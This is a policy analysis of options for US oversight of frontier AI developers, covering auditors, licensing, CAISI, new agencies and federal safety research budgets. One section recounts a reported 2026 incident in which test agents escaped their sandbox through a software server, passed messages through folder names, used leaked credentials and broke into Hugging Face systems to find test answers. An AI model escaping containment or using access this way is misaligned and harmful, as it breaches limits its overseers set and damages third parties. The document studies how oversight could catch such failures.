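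Their main condition is that the body should separate three jobs and fund each differently. AI companies should not fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested", but they could pay for shared testing tools, so that different evaluators get comparable results. Institutions with a record of public service would run the evaluations, for example RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, paired with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

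At present, a developer lets outsiders test one release at a time, under a confidentiality agreement, and can refuse the next request. Under the plan, each company would commit for several years to provide both funds and access, including access to models it uses only internally, and could not quietly withdraw either.

They argue that secrecy needs rules from the start because no FINRA examination has ever produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas a test showing how a model broke into a power station's network would. A body with early access to every leading model would also attract spies. They propose publishing ratings, sharing findings confidentially with the developer, and classifying the details of dangerous capabilities.

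Under the proposal, the body would also have to acknowledge how little its early results proved. It would certify a company's safety procedures and continuous monitoring, since a certificate for one model at one moment soon means little. It would offer evaluators careers and set conflict-of-interest rules, both meant to stop them from treating the job as a step towards a post at an AI company. Allied governments and public interest groups would have seats, and the body would examine effects on matters such as privacy.

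The proposal for separate funding is sound, but it gives up much of the appeal of an industry-funded body, because Congress or a foundation would have to pay for the standards instead of companies. Seats for allied governments would also be awkward on a body that handled American secrets, because the board would need a way to keep some findings from some of its members.

### Licensed auditors under the FRONTIER Act

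The FRONTIER Act would rely on independent verification organizations (IVOs) rather than create a single industry body. IVOs are private auditors that the under secretary for AI security would license to check AI developers' safety practices. An applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan covering its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new models.

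Only developers in the act's highest size class, probably five to ten companies, would have to hire an IVO. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta are almost certainly among them.

The company would choose and pay its auditor, which could see unredacted records, question staff and inspect systems. The auditor would examine the whole company, including its safety plan, management, risk monitoring and internal use of its own models. It would report at least every six months.

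It would apply an unusual standard, under which a company's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Heron, the imaginary model in the licensing example, is likely to produce $30 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $20 billion, so Heron passes. But its developer, Aldine, would collect much of the benefit, while most of the victims might never have used the model. And since nobody can yet credibly estimate that 1%, two honest auditors could reach opposite verdicts. Congress would do better to set a maximum acceptable risk, as nuclear regulators do.

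If Aldine's auditor delivers a bad report on June 1, the under secretary receives it the same day. Aldine has until June 15 to describe how it will fix the problems. The auditor then has a week to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes are adequate. Aldine can keep selling Heron throughout the process, but by July 1 it must send the under secretary a summary with that opinion and publish the report with sensitive details redacted.

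An auditor that believes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk has 72 hours to refer the case to the commerce secretary, who can then issue an emergency order. In other cases, the act is weak. Aldine could be fined up to $1 million a day for denying access, missing a deadline or misrepresenting the facts, but faces no clear penalty for admitting that it will do little about the auditor's recommendations.

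### Who chooses the auditor

An auditor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded AI testing with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that sold mortgage securities paid agencies to rate those securities, and could switch to a more generous agency. Many securities with the highest rating later collapsed.

A 2013 study of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, provides good experimental evidence on how to reduce this problem. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less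 likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI company's safety plan, but auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit have much the same incentives in both cases.

The FRONTIER Act allows for the rechecks by letting the under secretary order a further assessment to validate an auditor's findings, but it leaves out the random assignment and the central fund. A wider group of developers must undergo a simpler compliance audit each year. The act forbids payment for that audit that depends on the result, and it bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other. It does not apply those bans to the IVOs, although their judgments matter more, and the under secretary would have to write conflict-of-interest rules for them.

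A lax IVO would mainly risk losing its licence. The under secretary must revoke the licence if models the IVO verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the failing and the developer ignored its advice. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because victims of a disaster could sue a licensed auditor only over death or serious injury and would have to show wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence.

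The small number of clients makes it harder to keep auditors independent and to revoke their licences. If three IVOs shared seven companies, each would have two or three clients, and losing one could cost it a third or more of its income. Revoking a licence would be almost as awkward for the government, because it would leave two auditors for the whole industry. Accounting has had this problem since 2002, when the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, left only four firms big enough to audit most of the largest American companies. If the under secretary assigned the auditors and paid them from pooled fees, a company could not punish its auditor for a harsh report. This would probably protect auditors' independence more than any disclosure rule.

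### Private auditors or CAISI

Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, compares IVOs with testing by CAISI. He thinks CAISI would be the more straightforward choice, because everyone understands what a government regulator does, and it could use classified information more easily. Its disadvantages would be slowness and interference from the White House. He cites the June suspension of Anthropic's models, which came after another company found a way around one model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations.

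Sexton thinks IVOs might work faster and with less political pressure, but could end up approving whatever the companies that pay them submit. The commerce secretary would still decide whether to stop a model, so the process could become political when the stakes were highest. Sexton also objects that companies could release models without anyone's approval.

His case that private bodies would work faster than government rests partly on the Food and Drug Administration, which can take years to approve a product. That is a poor guide to AI testing, since medical trials are slow mainly because researchers must wait to see how patients respond. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, makes the better argument that licensed auditors can change their methods without waiting for Congress to amend a law. Fathom, a group that campaigns for independent verification, adds that auditors would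 compete to improve those methods. However, competition helps only if customers want rigorous audits, and some would prefer easy ones.

The lack of security clearances is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. Private contractors run nearly all of the Energy Department's national laboratories, and their staff handle nuclear secrets. An IVO could hire cleared specialists or use its right to subcontract part of an assessment. New clearances can take many months, so the government would have to start processing them before the first audits.

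A more serious difficulty is that the market for these audits barely exists. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) therefore argues that the government should conduct the audits itself at first and gradually hand them over to approved private firms. The government would keep the power to step in if those firms failed.

The FRONTIER Act would instead give companies a year to hire an IVO after the under secretary licensed the first one with room for a client. If the bill became law on February 1, 2027, the licensing rules would be due by July 31. If the first such licence followed on November 1, a company could wait until November 2028 to hire its auditor, and the first report might not arrive until May 2029. If the under secretary never licensed anyone, the duty to hire one would never begin. ARI's approach is safer because an administration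 could not suspend the checks by failing to issue licences.

The best argument for private auditors is pay. Most federal salaries are capped at about $200,000, and experienced researchers at the leading AI companies can earn several times that. An IVO could offer more and pass the cost on to its clients. It would probably recruit many of its staff from the companies it audits, so it would need rules on how soon they could audit a former employer or return to one.

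Fees would also protect the auditors from a government shutdown or a hostile appropriations committee, but they would not pay for the officials who license the auditors. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* takes its title from this gap. Whichever route Congress chooses, Sexton wants it to give CAISI at least $100 million a year, up from the $15 million he says the centre has now, to develop the safety procedures that either kind of tester would use.

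## A new body or existing agencies: the arguments compared

Congress has to decide who should have authority over the developers, whoever pays for the testing. Senators Mitt Romney (R-Utah), Jerry Moran (R-Kansas), Jack Reed (D-Rhode Island) and Angus King (I-Maine) set out that choice in April 2024. AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents, reproduces their text as *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) and labels it "enacted", but it was only a proposal.

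The senators described the oversight they wanted but left open who should carry it out. Companies that sell or rent large amounts of computing power would check who their customers were and report big purchases. A developer would notify the overseer before using more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and would need a licence to release it. The overseer could license a low-risk model for anyone to download and a riskier one only for vetted customers. The licensing review would cover only biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear dangers, so a model that was hard to control but posed none of these dangers could pass.

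The senators said this work could go to a new agency, the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, or a committee of departments like the one that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. A committee could draw on experts from across the government, but disagreements between departments could delay its decisions, and it would probably have few inspectors of its own. In December 2024 Romney introduced a bill to assign the work to Commerce. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later.

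Some later proposals fall between a new body and an existing one. A bill from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) would give the commerce secretary 90 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. A June draft from the House Science Committee (2026) provides for a study of whether CAISI should become a separate agency within the Commerce Department, and what further authority and money it should have.

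### The case for a new agency

The case for a new body starts from a gap in the law. The 2024 framework justified a new agency on the grounds that frontier models pose "novel risks that do not fit neatly within existing agency jurisdictions". Sanders and Casar, El-Sayed and ControlAI also want a new body. The evidence for the gap is good, since no agency has clear authority to make a developer submit a model for testing before release. But Congress could fill the gap by giving an existing department more power, as the FRONTIER Act would, so this argument shows a need for new law but not necessarily a new agency.

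Advocates also argue that general-purpose models create risks that no regulator of a single industry can handle. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, gives the fullest version of this argument. A banking regulator can check how a bank uses a model to assess loans. But if the model learned during training to deceive people, neither the regulator nor the bank is likely to find out.

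Rules on how people use AI can also be far too broad. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a Texas bill that would have required risk plans for AI with a material effect on someone's access to jobs, credit or other services. A business that advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write one, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Legislators dropped this version of the bill in 2025. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is convincing, though it relies on reasoning and examples rather than data. It supports having one overseer for AI developers while banking regulators continue to supervise banks.

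Another argument is that a standards institute should not also be an enforcer. Baird's point that NIST is not a regulator lends some support to this. A company may be more willing to show its failures to testers who cannot fine it. Similarly, in American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot punish anyone, and the Federal Aviation Administration enforces the rules.

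There is little evidence that this would matter for AI. Nobody knows whether developers would become less open with CAISI if it could impose penalties, and their willingness to cooperate would matter less if the law required it. The argument is also compatible with leaving the technical work where it is. In 2002, Congress gave NIST the job of investigating serious building failures, and local authorities still enforce the building codes. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed a similar division of work for AI in October. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, NIST would write the safety standards, and independent auditors would verify that developers met them before releasing a model.

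The last argument is that a single body could concentrate scarce experts. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who do not propose a new agency, agree that technical skill in government is scarce and warn against spreading it thinly. A team that had tested every leading model could also recognise a weakness it had seen before. But unless a new agency took over CAISI's staff, it would compete with CAISI for the same few people, and it would still have to borrow nuclear specialists from the Energy Department.

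### The case against

Sceptics reply that existing law already covers most of the harm. *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, endorses Senator Cruz's view that the government can already pursue misuse and crime through consumer protection and other laws. The claim is fair for fraud or discrimination, which are usually still illegal when done with AI. It is much weaker for an accident inside a laboratory that harms another company, because no consumer has bought anything and perhaps nobody has intended a crime.

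R Street's article also praises Cruz's bill to let the White House science office waive regulations for AI companies for two years at a time, on the grounds that many existing rules are out of date. Someone who thinks old regulations fit AI badly has less reason to rely on the agencies that wrote them, although existing law could cover most AI harms and still contain many bad rules.

A more practical objection is that a new agency would take years to staff. Hassabis made a similar argument for an industry-funded body, which he said could start sooner. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, for example, opened a year after Congress created it in July 2010, and the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. By contrast, the Homeland Security Department took over most of its 22 component agencies in March 2003, just over three months after its founding law, because the staff already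 existed. The agencies took much longer to work well together. ControlAI's plan to build a commission around the existing testing institute would save time in the same way, although the institute is tiny and has no inspectors.

Critics also fear that companies or politicians would capture a single regulator. Treasury Secretary Bessent has warned of capture by the large laboratories, and Sexton has warned of White House interference. Capture is a real danger, but spreading the work among existing agencies does not remove it. Until 2010, one office of the Interior Department both collected revenue from offshore drilling and regulated its safety. The department split the office after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The trouble came from combining the two jobs, and the Commerce Department would have a similar conflict under the FRONTIER Act.

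The evidence of political interference also comes mainly from existing departments. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal oversight, claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", but names no cases. The June suspension of Anthropic's models, which were already in use, shows that an administration can do roughly this without a new regulator. Now that the president can probably dismiss commissioners at will, a commission would offer less protection against such interference than its supporters once hoped.

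The remaining objection is that a fixed mandate soon goes out of date. Fathom supports the FRONTIER Act but says that trying to write perfect, permanent rules will fail. R Street cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that agencies had never updated 68% of federal regulations and had updated another 17% only once. Those figures overstate the problem, since some rules don't need to change, and they count against existing agencies at least as much as against a new one. AI itself provides better evidence, because the usual legal definition of a dangerous model was already running into problems within months of the framework's publication.

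### Regulating companies instead of models

That definition relies on training computation, and Ball and Ramakrishnan trace its difficulties to OpenAI's o1, which appeared in September 2024. OpenAI trained o1 to work through a problem before answering, so it did better with more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, though it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The threshold did not count computation during use, which had become an important source of ability.

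Even the computation used in training is hard to define. If a developer uses one model to write practice material for another, Congress would have to decide whether to count the computation used by both. It would also have to decide how to count a training run that fails halfway and restarts. If a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, and the company uses it to build an equally capable model below the threshold, Congress would have to decide whether the law covers the new model. Each question has several reasonable answers, and companies would press for the one that exempted their models.

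Congress could try to define a dangerous model by what it does, but a developer that wanted to avoid regulation would then have a reason not to look for dangerous behaviour. Developers could evade Hassabis's benchmark test in a similar way.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore apply the law to companies. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Spending changes more slowly than technology, and generalist legislators can understand it. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration and take no position on what the companies should have to do.

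They compare AI with banking. A regulator can approve a drug once because a pill does not normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its management fails, so supervisors watch the whole bank. An AI company can likewise create danger without changing a model. It might let a spy steal the design of its next system, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its security, or run hundreds of small models that together achieve more than a single large one.

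A spending test would miss a company that built a dangerous model cheaply, and a developer might stay under the threshold by moving some of its costs to a partner. Which companies are covered also depends on the period measured. A company that spent $400 million a year would never meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, but after three years it would meet the FRONTIER Act's requirement of $1 billion over 36 months. ARI would cover a developer that spent $100 million in a year on training and had trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10^26 operations. That would include smaller companies but bring back the problems of counting computation.

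Sceptics can accept much of the proposal because it would leave start-ups alone. Ball joined the Trump White House's science office after writing the paper. The proposal doesn't settle whether a new agency should supervise companies, but it suggests that the supervisor needs people who can examine a company's security, staffing and internal experiments, which is a different skill from testing a finished model.

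### The breach of Hugging Face

The attack of July 2026 is a good test of these arguments because OpenAI has published a detailed chronology of it. The chronology is the company's account of its own failure, so it may be incomplete. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and use software flaws. Their test environment was supposed to have no direct internet access, and they got the software they needed through a program called Artifactory.

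According to OpenAI, the warning signs began two months earlier. On May 8 an agent that could not open the files for a task tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory. On May 12 another agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file, and within about a day others were adding notes. By May 26 some agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around that time.

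On June 26 agents taking the ExploitGym test gained administrator access to Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and staff traced the activity to the test, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Late on July 4 the agents' heavy use crashed Artifactory. On July 5 staff shut it down after discovering that agents had taken control of it. They fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the cyber tests on July 7.

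On July 8 agents reached the internet again, and on July 9 one did so through another unknown flaw. They had also built a new message board out of folder names. On July 10 an agent found 14 users' Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Between July 11 and July 13 agents used such credentials, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run their own code on 41 of the company's production machines and download four private collections of code. They were looking for solutions to the test.

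Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI system had broken into the company's systems. The company did not know whose AI it was and had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data.

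An alarm on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to files that contained Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI linked the credentials to the attack on July 20, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI told the public on July 21. Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* reported on July 23 that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had received a briefing. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) noted on July 24 that neither company had given the exact date of the attack.

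OpenAI first described the more capable of the two models involved as "pre-release". In a July 28 update to its announcement, OpenAI (2026) clarified that this model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company was testing with reduced safeguards. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype on July 25, and on August 26 it published the technical report that contains most of these dates.

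### What each body would have known, and could have done

This comparison assumes that each proposed body had been operating since January 2026 with its rules already in force. That assumption is generous to all of them, since several would have needed a year or more to reach that point.

An advisory commission would have learned of the attack from the news on July 16 and of OpenAI's part in it on July 21. It could not have stopped anything, but with subpoena power it could have run a better inquiry than the one that took place. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent review but limited it to July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That left out the alarm of June 27 and the discovery of July 5. A commission could have demanded those records and questioned the staff who let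 the test continue. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, similarly wants Congress to question company staff under oath about an AI swarm's takeover of an OpenAI research cluster, because he thinks the public still lacks the full story.

A licensing regulator's power to intervene would have depended on when a company needs the licence. Under the 2024 framework, OpenAI would have given notice before training the prototype if the model was above the threshold, but it would have needed a licence only to release the model, which it never planned to do. ControlAI's licence applies to training, so the regulator could have set conditions on how OpenAI tested the prototype. If those conditions had included the Heron example's three-day deadline for incident reports, a report on the July 5 discovery would have been due on July 8. The regulator would then have had three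 days to halt the tests before the attack began.

The regulator might not have used its powers. OpenAI's staff knew far more than an inspector would have, and on July 7 they believed it was safe to continue. An inspector could not have known about a flaw that nobody had found. The regulator could still have required, more crudely, that tests of hacking skills run only in environments with no route to the internet. That would have worked even if nobody knew which route the agents would use.

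CAISI had no right to any information. OpenAI could have told it at any time, and Kratsios, whom Lutnick had invited to help manage the centre, knew by July 23 at the latest. But the centre could not have ordered OpenAI to do anything.

The FRONTIER Act's under secretary might have known about the incident by July 8, since the act requires critical safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours. These include "loss of control" of a model, which the act does not define. OpenAI could have argued that its agents were still under its control when they took over an internal software server. It could also have argued that the act did not cover the prototype. The company describes the prototype only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so outsiders cannot be sure that training it took more than 10^26 operations, the act's threshold.

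The act would also let members of the public submit reports, so Hugging Face could have alerted the under secretary itself, and an OpenAI employee could have done so in May. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the act dropped the June draft's whistleblower protections, so the employee would have risked being fired.

Even a fully informed under secretary could not have stopped the tests. The commerce secretary could have, but only by finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and an agent's control of one internal server on July 5 would have been weak evidence of such a risk. Fathom wants the sponsors to give the government ways to make companies fix safety gaps earlier, and this case supports that. The power to pause a particular test until the developer had repaired its environment would have been enough.

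The length of the reporting deadline matters. A separate bill, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, PYMNTS reports. In the most serious cases, the department would have to tell Congress within 48 hours. A seven-day deadline counted from July 5 would have fallen on July 12, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems.

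Hassabis's industry-funded body would have learned of the attack when everyone else did, because developers would send it models they were about to release, and OpenAI was not going to release the prototype. The body that Nguyen and colleagues proposed would have done better, because companies would commit to giving it access to their internal models.

| Body | When it would have known | What it could have ordered |
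|---|---|---|
| Advisory commission with subpoena power | July 16 for the attack, July 21 for OpenAI's role | Testimony and documents, after the event |
| Regulator that licenses training | By July 8, if the licence required incident reports within three days | A halt to the tests, repairs, or loss of the licence |
| CAISI as it stands | July 21, unless OpenAI told it earlier | Nothing |
| FRONTIER Act under secretary | By July 8, if the takeover of Artifactory counted as loss of control; otherwise about July 21 | Nothing alone; the commerce secretary could suspend the model if the risk was imminent and catastrophic |
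| Hassabis's industry-funded body | July 21 | Nothing, because OpenAI did not plan to release the prototype |

The breach is therefore a better argument for new powers than for a new agency. Moving the FRONTIER Act's office into an independent commission would change neither of its entries in the table. Defining loss of control more clearly and adding a power to pause tests would improve both. The breach also supports Ball and Ramakrishnan's position, because the failure was in the company's handling of several alarms, which no examination of a finished model would have revealed.

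One case is not enough to settle the design. A terrorist using a released model to make a pathogen would be a different problem, and testing models before release might do more to prevent it.

### The minimum that any design should include

Some advocates now list what the responsible body must be able to do, without arguing for a particular body. ARI, for example, is neutral on whether the Commerce Department or several agencies should have the authority, but its plan requires three functions: setting safety standards, checking that companies meet them, and monitoring how far companies have automated their own AI research.

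The government would set minimum standards for each developer's safety plan in five areas: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. It could revise the standards regularly but never reduce the level of protection. This would stop a company from quietly weakening a promise, though it could also prevent the government from relaxing a first standard that was too strict. The whole system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

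ARI would start with government examiners, including a permanent team for the developers' safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks. If a market in private auditors developed, each company would later face one government and one private examination in each area. Eventually two private auditors would examine each area, one chosen by the company and the other by the government. Fees would pass through a fund that the regulator controlled, and no auditor could depend too heavily on one client. This would remove much of the incentive for leniency that the FRONTIER Act leaves in place. The workload would be large, however, because seven developers and five areas would require 35 government examinations in each round before any private auditor took part.

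Companies would also report quarterly on how much of their AI research ran without people, and would report a major change within four business days. These reports would let the government track how quickly AI was taking over the work of improving AI, information that companies now have commercial reasons to keep private.

ARI's plan would also let senior officials halt development, internal use or release in an emergency. The order would take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The plan covers models that a company uses only internally, so it could have applied to OpenAI's prototype. An order on July 8 would have lasted until July 11, the day the attack on Hugging Face began. The government would have needed substantial evidence of severe and imminent harm to persuade a judge to extend it. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days would have left more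 time to find the remaining flaws.

A coalition of 20 organisations made a shorter list of demands in a letter to the Senate on September 16, which ARI (2026) published and signed. The other signatories include Consumer Reports, Common Cause, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, so support extends well beyond groups that specialise in AI. The coalition wants the government, rather than the companies, to set binding safety standards. It also wants compulsory independent audits, with models examined both before a company uses them internally and before it releases them, and a federal minimum that states can exceed.

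The letter does not specify which agency should do any of this. That omission probably helped keep the coalition together, but it leaves some of the hardest decisions unaddressed, including who could stop a dangerous test and on what evidence. OpenAI's record only partly supports the letter's claim that companies have not been fully transparent about incidents with unreleased models. The company announced its role within about a day of discovering it, but did not publish its full account of the warnings in May and June until late August.

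An existing agency may have a political advantage even if the arguments are inconclusive. Cantwell, who wants NIST to write the standards, is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee in January. A new regulator would need its own law, which Trump could veto. Wiblin, who expects AI regulation to end up at CAISI, suggests putting money for the centre into a spending or defence bill that the president would find hard to reject. The money would pay for more testers, but CAISI would still need separate authority to order a company to stop a test.

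## How much the federal government spends on AI safety research

The federal government publishes no figure for its spending on AI safety research. Available budgets suggest a total between about $17 million and about $1 billion for fiscal year 2025, depending mainly on what counts as safety research. This research matters to CAISI because hiring more testers would help only if they had good tests to run, and those tests come from research.

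### How agencies report AI research

The best official count of AI research comes from the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), through which federal agencies coordinate their work on computing. Agencies divide this work among 12 categories, one of which is AI, and estimate how much AI research falls within the other 11. NITRD calls the AI category "core AI" and the AI research in the other categories the "AI crosscut". A grant for a new machine-learning method is core AI, while the AI part of a robotics project belongs to the crosscut.

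The latest edition, NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), lists $2,357.4 million for core AI and $1,833.9 million for the crosscut in fiscal year 2025, a total of about $4.19 billion.

| Agency | Core AI, $ million | AI crosscut, $ million | Total, $ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | 289.2 | 975.7 | 1,264.9 | 30% |
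| NSF | 549.4 | 340.7 | 890.1 | 21% |
| Defense Department | 753.8 | 100.7 | 854.5 | 20% |
| Energy Department | 481.0 | 164.7 | 645.7 | 15% |
| NIST | 47.1 | 8.4 | 55.5 | 1% |
| All others | 236.9 | 243.7 | 480.6 | 11% |

The largest share goes to medical research, and more than half of the medical crosscut is for managing and analysing large sets of data.

The same edition gives $2.8 billion for 2026, but that was the president's request. NITRD published it in May 2026, months after Congress had settled the year's budget and rejected many of the proposed cuts. NSF, for example, received 124% more than the president had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026). The 2025 total is therefore the latest based on what Congress provided.

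Nobody can work out the safety share from these tables, because each agency reports a single amount for core AI. NITRD's description of the category includes research on "interpretability, controllability, and steerability", meaning how well people can understand and direct a system, but it puts this under the same heading as defences against AI-assisted hacking and gives no amount for either. NSF's $549.4 million would include both a grant to find out why a model deceives its users and a grant to make it plan faster, without listing them separately.

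Even the totals for AI spending are uncertain. The Congressional Research Service explains that the government has no central source of research money, that each agency draws up its own research budget, and that agencies report their research inconsistently. For example, NSF's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a chapter of its 2026 budget request, puts the agency's AI spending for 2024 at $635.65 million and warns that the figure may overlap with other programmes. NITRD's figure for NSF in the same year is $824.9 million. For the 2026 request, NSF's figure is the higher one, at $655.23 million compared with NITRD's $516.7 million.

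NITRD has also changed its own total for 2024, from about $3.0 billion (including supplemental funds) in an earlier count to $3.9 billion in the new edition. NITRD described the earlier series as "nondefense", although that series listed several Pentagon offices. Without the Defense Department, the new figure falls to $3.1 billion, so most of the gap probably comes from counting military research differently.

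A separate figure for AI safety spending would be easy to add. NITRD already reports advanced wireless research separately from the wider category of communication networks, and Congress could require the same for AI safety. Congress would need to define AI safety carefully, since agencies would have a reason to relabel ordinary reliability work as safety research.

### A floor and a ceiling

Until Congress does that, the best anyone can do is set a lower and an upper limit, which are given here for fiscal year 2025. The lower limit counts only programmes whose stated purpose is AI safety, evaluation or robustness. The upper limit counts everything an agency might describe as trustworthy or secure AI.

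| Item | $ million |
|---|---|
| CAISI | 10 |
| NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, at most | 7 |
| **Floor** | **17** |
| One third of core AI at all agencies | 786 |
| AI-related cybersecurity research in the crosscut | 200 |
| **Ceiling** | **986** |

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 to 2026. *NIST Budget Update*, a presentation by NIST officials Gates and Szakal (2026), puts the centre's budget at $11 million, and Sexton's memo for Third Way puts it at $15 million. NIST may be adding money from its general research funds. The NSF programme planned to award up to $20 million in grants lasting up to three years, or at most about $7 million a year, and a private foundation contributed part of the $20 million.

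The floor leaves out work by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for high-risk military research, and by its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, IARPA. Both have run programmes to test AI systems or protect them from attack. If four such programmes cost $15 million a year each, which is only a guess, the floor would rise to $77 million.

The ceiling depends on a cruder assumption, that funding is split equally among the six areas of work into which NITRD divides core AI. Two of those areas, security and evaluation standards, roughly match "trustworthy or secure AI", so an equal split would give them a third of the money. There is no evidence that the split is equal. If the two areas received a tenth of the money, the ceiling would be about $436 million, and if they received half, it would be about $1.4 billion.

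The cybersecurity item also covers more than AI safety research. It includes AI that defends ordinary computer networks, and a third of it comes from a health research agency. The ceiling would also include a project to make a cancer-detection model work equally well on scans from different hospitals. That is valuable research on robustness, but a regulator would learn little from it about a model that breaks out of its test environment.

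Some federal figures for AI research overlap, so adding them can count the same money twice. CAISI's money is part of the $55 million that Congress provided for NIST's AI research in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*, so adding the two would count $10 million twice. The National AI Research Institutes, which are university centres that NSF leads, drew on the budgets of NSF, NIST and the departments of Defense, Education and Agriculture in 2024. An institute's announced budget may therefore include money that several agencies also report. NITRD avoids double counting between its own two columns by reporting each dollar as either core AI or crosscut. The floor and the ceiling do overlap, so adding them together would double count.

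Secret research could be missing entirely from these figures. NITRD lists the NSA and IARPA among its participants, but its tables have no line for IARPA, and its Defense Department total doesn't include NSA spending. Both agencies have good reasons to study how AI systems fail. Their work could be worth far more than the minimum estimate of federal spending, but a civilian regulator or a university might never see the results.

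The ceiling, about 24% of the $4.19 billion total, is almost 60 times the floor, about 0.4%. Actual spending on AI safety research, as opposed to useful work on reliability, is probably much nearer the floor, because so much of the total pays for medicine, data analysis and better AI.

Some much larger sums in the news have little to do with safety. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes a pledge to fund the use of AI in science that is 500 times CAISI's annual budget. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Pentagon has requested $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, which is 11 times NITRD's total for AI research.

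The minimum the federal government spends on AI safety research could rise soon, because the administration has asked for $28 million for CAISI in fiscal year 2027, which would roughly double its funding. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) keeps the agency's AI request at the previous year's $655.23 million. Congress has not settled either amount. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five spending bills on November 12, and the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* notes that the current stopgap funding expires on December 11.

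### Britain, philanthropy and the developers

There appears to be no published estimate of the federal total to check these sums against. The published comparisons mostly concern the testing centre. *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024), by the Center for AI Policy, a campaign group, found that the United States had announced less for its institute than Britain, the European Union, Canada or Singapore. The group added that the commitments covered different periods, and that the American figure was "middling at best" once converted to an annual amount. Canada, for example, had promised 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, which is less per year than CAISI receives.

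Britain's lead is much clearer. Its institute, now called the AI Security Institute, started in 2023 with £100 million ($126 million), which was start-up money rather than an annual budget. That was more than ten times the American allocation, according to *AI Highlights from the Biden Administrations FY2025 Budget Proposal*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. By 2025 the institute had about £66 million (roughly $88 million) a year, from an economy about an eighth the size of America's. This pays for staff and testing as well as research. In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research on keeping AI systems under control, with contributions from companies and foundations.

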